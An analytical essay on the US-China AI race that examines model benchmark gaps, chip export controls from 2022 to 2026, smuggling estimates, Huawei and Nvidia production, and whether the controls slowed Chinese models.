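Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) called it potentially historic for that reason. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the same score and ranks the model fourth.

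By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the same index, with a score of only 46 or 47, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A revision of the index could explain the lower score, but the gap to the leaders had also widened. The article also reported that the model had reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days on another measure, the Progress Index. That index was only about a month old, so its three-month figure deserves less weight than the ECI's estimate of four to five months for Kimi K3.

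Other informed estimates are slightly longer. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and The New York Times have each put the gap at about six months, as Schmidt did in October 2026.

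## Did the US lead in computing power last?

The United States kept a very large lead in computing power even as Chinese models came within about half a year of American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Schmidt was right in May 2024 that China was short of chips, but the shortage held back its best models less than he expected.

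### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed its first general controls on advanced chips, covering those above certain technical limits. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then made versions for China that stayed under the limits. One was the H800, which does arithmetic as fast as Nvidia's flagship H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Commerce extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then introduced the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when Commerce began requiring a licence for them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

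Three months later the Trump administration let H20 sales resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. This time Beijing restricted the imports.

Much the same happened with the H200, a faster chip that Trump agreed to allow into China after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026 and had cleared about ten Chinese companies by May. In July, a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China approved the first deliveries in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

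On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the previous quarter, and cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for at most $4,000, far below any plausible price for an H200, so either most of the chips were not part of that quarter's licensed sales or the count is too high.

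### Smuggling and renting

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate's 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

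Epoch estimated the number in two ways. Indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legal supply chains gave a median of 530,000, while reports on sellers inside China gave 700,000. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that has been discovered, which Epoch assumed was between 10 and 80 percent.

Public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of these come from one American indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Another large share involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, but trade statistics support them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded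 only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in other countries, which was generally legal. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as closing a way around the existing controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries face extra licensing. Before the rule, a developer in Beijing could train a model on chips in Malaysia, and no estimate of China's share would include those chips. The 10 percent figure therefore understates the computing power Chinese companies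 could use, though it is unknown by how much.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 22 million worldwide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a lower world total of 17.1 million. An older Epoch count of AI chip clusters in May 2025 put China's share of computing power at 15 percent and the US share at about three-quarters. Cluster counts probably miss many Chinese sites, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese cluster data as a lower bound.

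The gap in new chips is wider than the gap in the existing stock. Epoch AI compared the expected 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with Nvidia's:

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6× |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26× |

Nvidia's and Huawei's output differs from their countries' chip supply because Nvidia sells worldwide, Google and Amazon supply many other American chips, and China has other chipmakers and imports. But if 72 percent of Nvidia's output goes to the US, that alone is about 19 times Huawei's production, while the existing American stock is only about seven times China's. Unless China gets far more chips from elsewhere, its share will fall.

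Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Compared with Nvidia's newer B300, its disadvantage is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950 and $40,000 for the B300, which makes the B300 about 3.4 times better value for arithmetic and no better for moving data to and from memory. That fits Schmidt's description of the controls as a cost tax. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one system, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

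Huawei can't make as many chips as China wants, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Its leading chip of 2025 used Korean memory and processor dies made in Taiwan, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

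Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. If the chips at both sites ran at a third of their theoretical speed, Horinger could repeat all the training behind DeepSeek's R1 in under two days. A training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest in the table below, would take about seven months at Horinger and about two weeks at Colossus 2.

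### Training compute and capability

Epoch AI also estimates the training compute of individual models and gives a confidence level for each estimate. The ECI scores here come from its data up to December 2025, so some differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | US | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 125.8 |
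| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | China | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (Feb 2025) | US | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (Jul 2025) | US | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | US | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Sep 2025) | China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

R1 used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scores more than 13 points higher. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 33 times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and scores only about two points higher.

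These figures are too uncertain to show that compute hardly matters. Both compute figures are speculative, so the real ratio could be very different. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max (139.8 to 153.2) contains its entire range for Grok 4 (145.1 to 149.4), so the true difference could be several points in either direction.

Laboratories also differ in how well they use compute, and xAI seems to have used it unusually badly. GPT-5 beat Grok 4, another American model, with about an eighth of the compute, if Epoch's estimates are right. Qwen3-Max used less than a quarter of GPT-5's compute and scored nearly five points lower than GPT-5, which looks much more like a normal return on compute.

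Training later also helps a developer, because it can copy published methods, skip experiments others have tried, and perhaps train on a stronger model's answers. Kimi K2 Thinking came ten months after R1 and scored almost six points higher with about 5 percent more compute. Better methods must explain most of that gain, but American laboratories can use better methods too, and they have more chips. Measuring the effect of compute would require knowing how well Alibaba would have done with 33 times as much, which the table doesn't show.

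### What DeepSeek's training cost covered

The best-known evidence that compute had stopped mattering was DeepSeek's estimate that it cost about $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The figure is plausible for what it covers. Epoch estimates V3's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is about a third of the H800's theoretical speed at standard 16-bit precision, which is normal for a large run, so there is no need to suppose that DeepSeek secretly used many more chips for the run.

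But the $5.6 million covers only the official training run. DeepSeek's report says that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of serving users, the later training that turned V3 into R1, and the purchase of the hardware. The cluster's 2,048 H800s would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. In January 2025, many people compared the figure with an American company's total spending on AI, which covers far more than one training run.

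### What else compute is needed for

The experiments that DeepSeek left out of its figure also need chips. Developers test new ideas on small models before committing to a large training run, and a laboratory with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas, or test them at a larger scale. If AI systems take over much of the research, as Schmidt expected, how many of them a company can run will also depend on its chips.

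Compute also limits how many people and agents a finished model can serve. ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of announcing Kimi K3 because demand had nearly reached its capacity. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said this showed that Moonshot didn't have enough chips for the surge, but he thought the main reason was probably that the company had underestimated demand. He also noted that popular launches generally strain computing capacity. The episode is therefore weak evidence about export controls, but it does show that a company can have one of the best models in the world and be unable to sell it to everyone who wants it.

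### Did the controls work?

Critics of the controls can point out that two years after the US restricted chips in 2022, China's best models were only months behind. The restrictions also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train them. By August 2026, James thought it was too late for Nvidia to win back the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called conceding China "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but Beijing's reluctance to let in even licensed chips suggests he was right about the direction of Chinese policy.

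Supporters reply that the controls work with a delay. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. China could legally import H20s until April 2025, and Huawei was still using foreign parts in 2026. On this view, the Chinese models of 2024 and 2025 were built mostly with chips the controls did not yet block, and the chip shortage will hurt more as training runs grow and stockpiles run out.

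*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping the controls. It says three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is consistent with Epoch's figures, since an H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, and three million of them would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. But the paper's claim that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output looks wrong. A hundred times Epoch's estimate for Huawei in 2026 would be nearly four times Nvidia's output that year.

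The controls have clearly kept China short of chips, which was their direct purpose, but their effect on its models is less clear. Chinese developers caught up despite the controls, but they might have caught up sooner, or overtaken the US, with free access to Nvidia's best chips. Enforcement was also uneven. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its export blacklist since October 2025, AsiaOne reported.

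The delay argument is plausible, but its supporters could use it to excuse any result unless they say when the delay should end. Epoch's forecast for Huawei suggests it should end by 2028. If chips matter as much as supporters believe, and China doesn't find another large supply, Chinese models should fall further behind by then. The evidence for this is weak so far. The lag in months has not clearly grown since late 2024, although the gap in ECI points was somewhat larger at Kimi K3's release than in May 2024.
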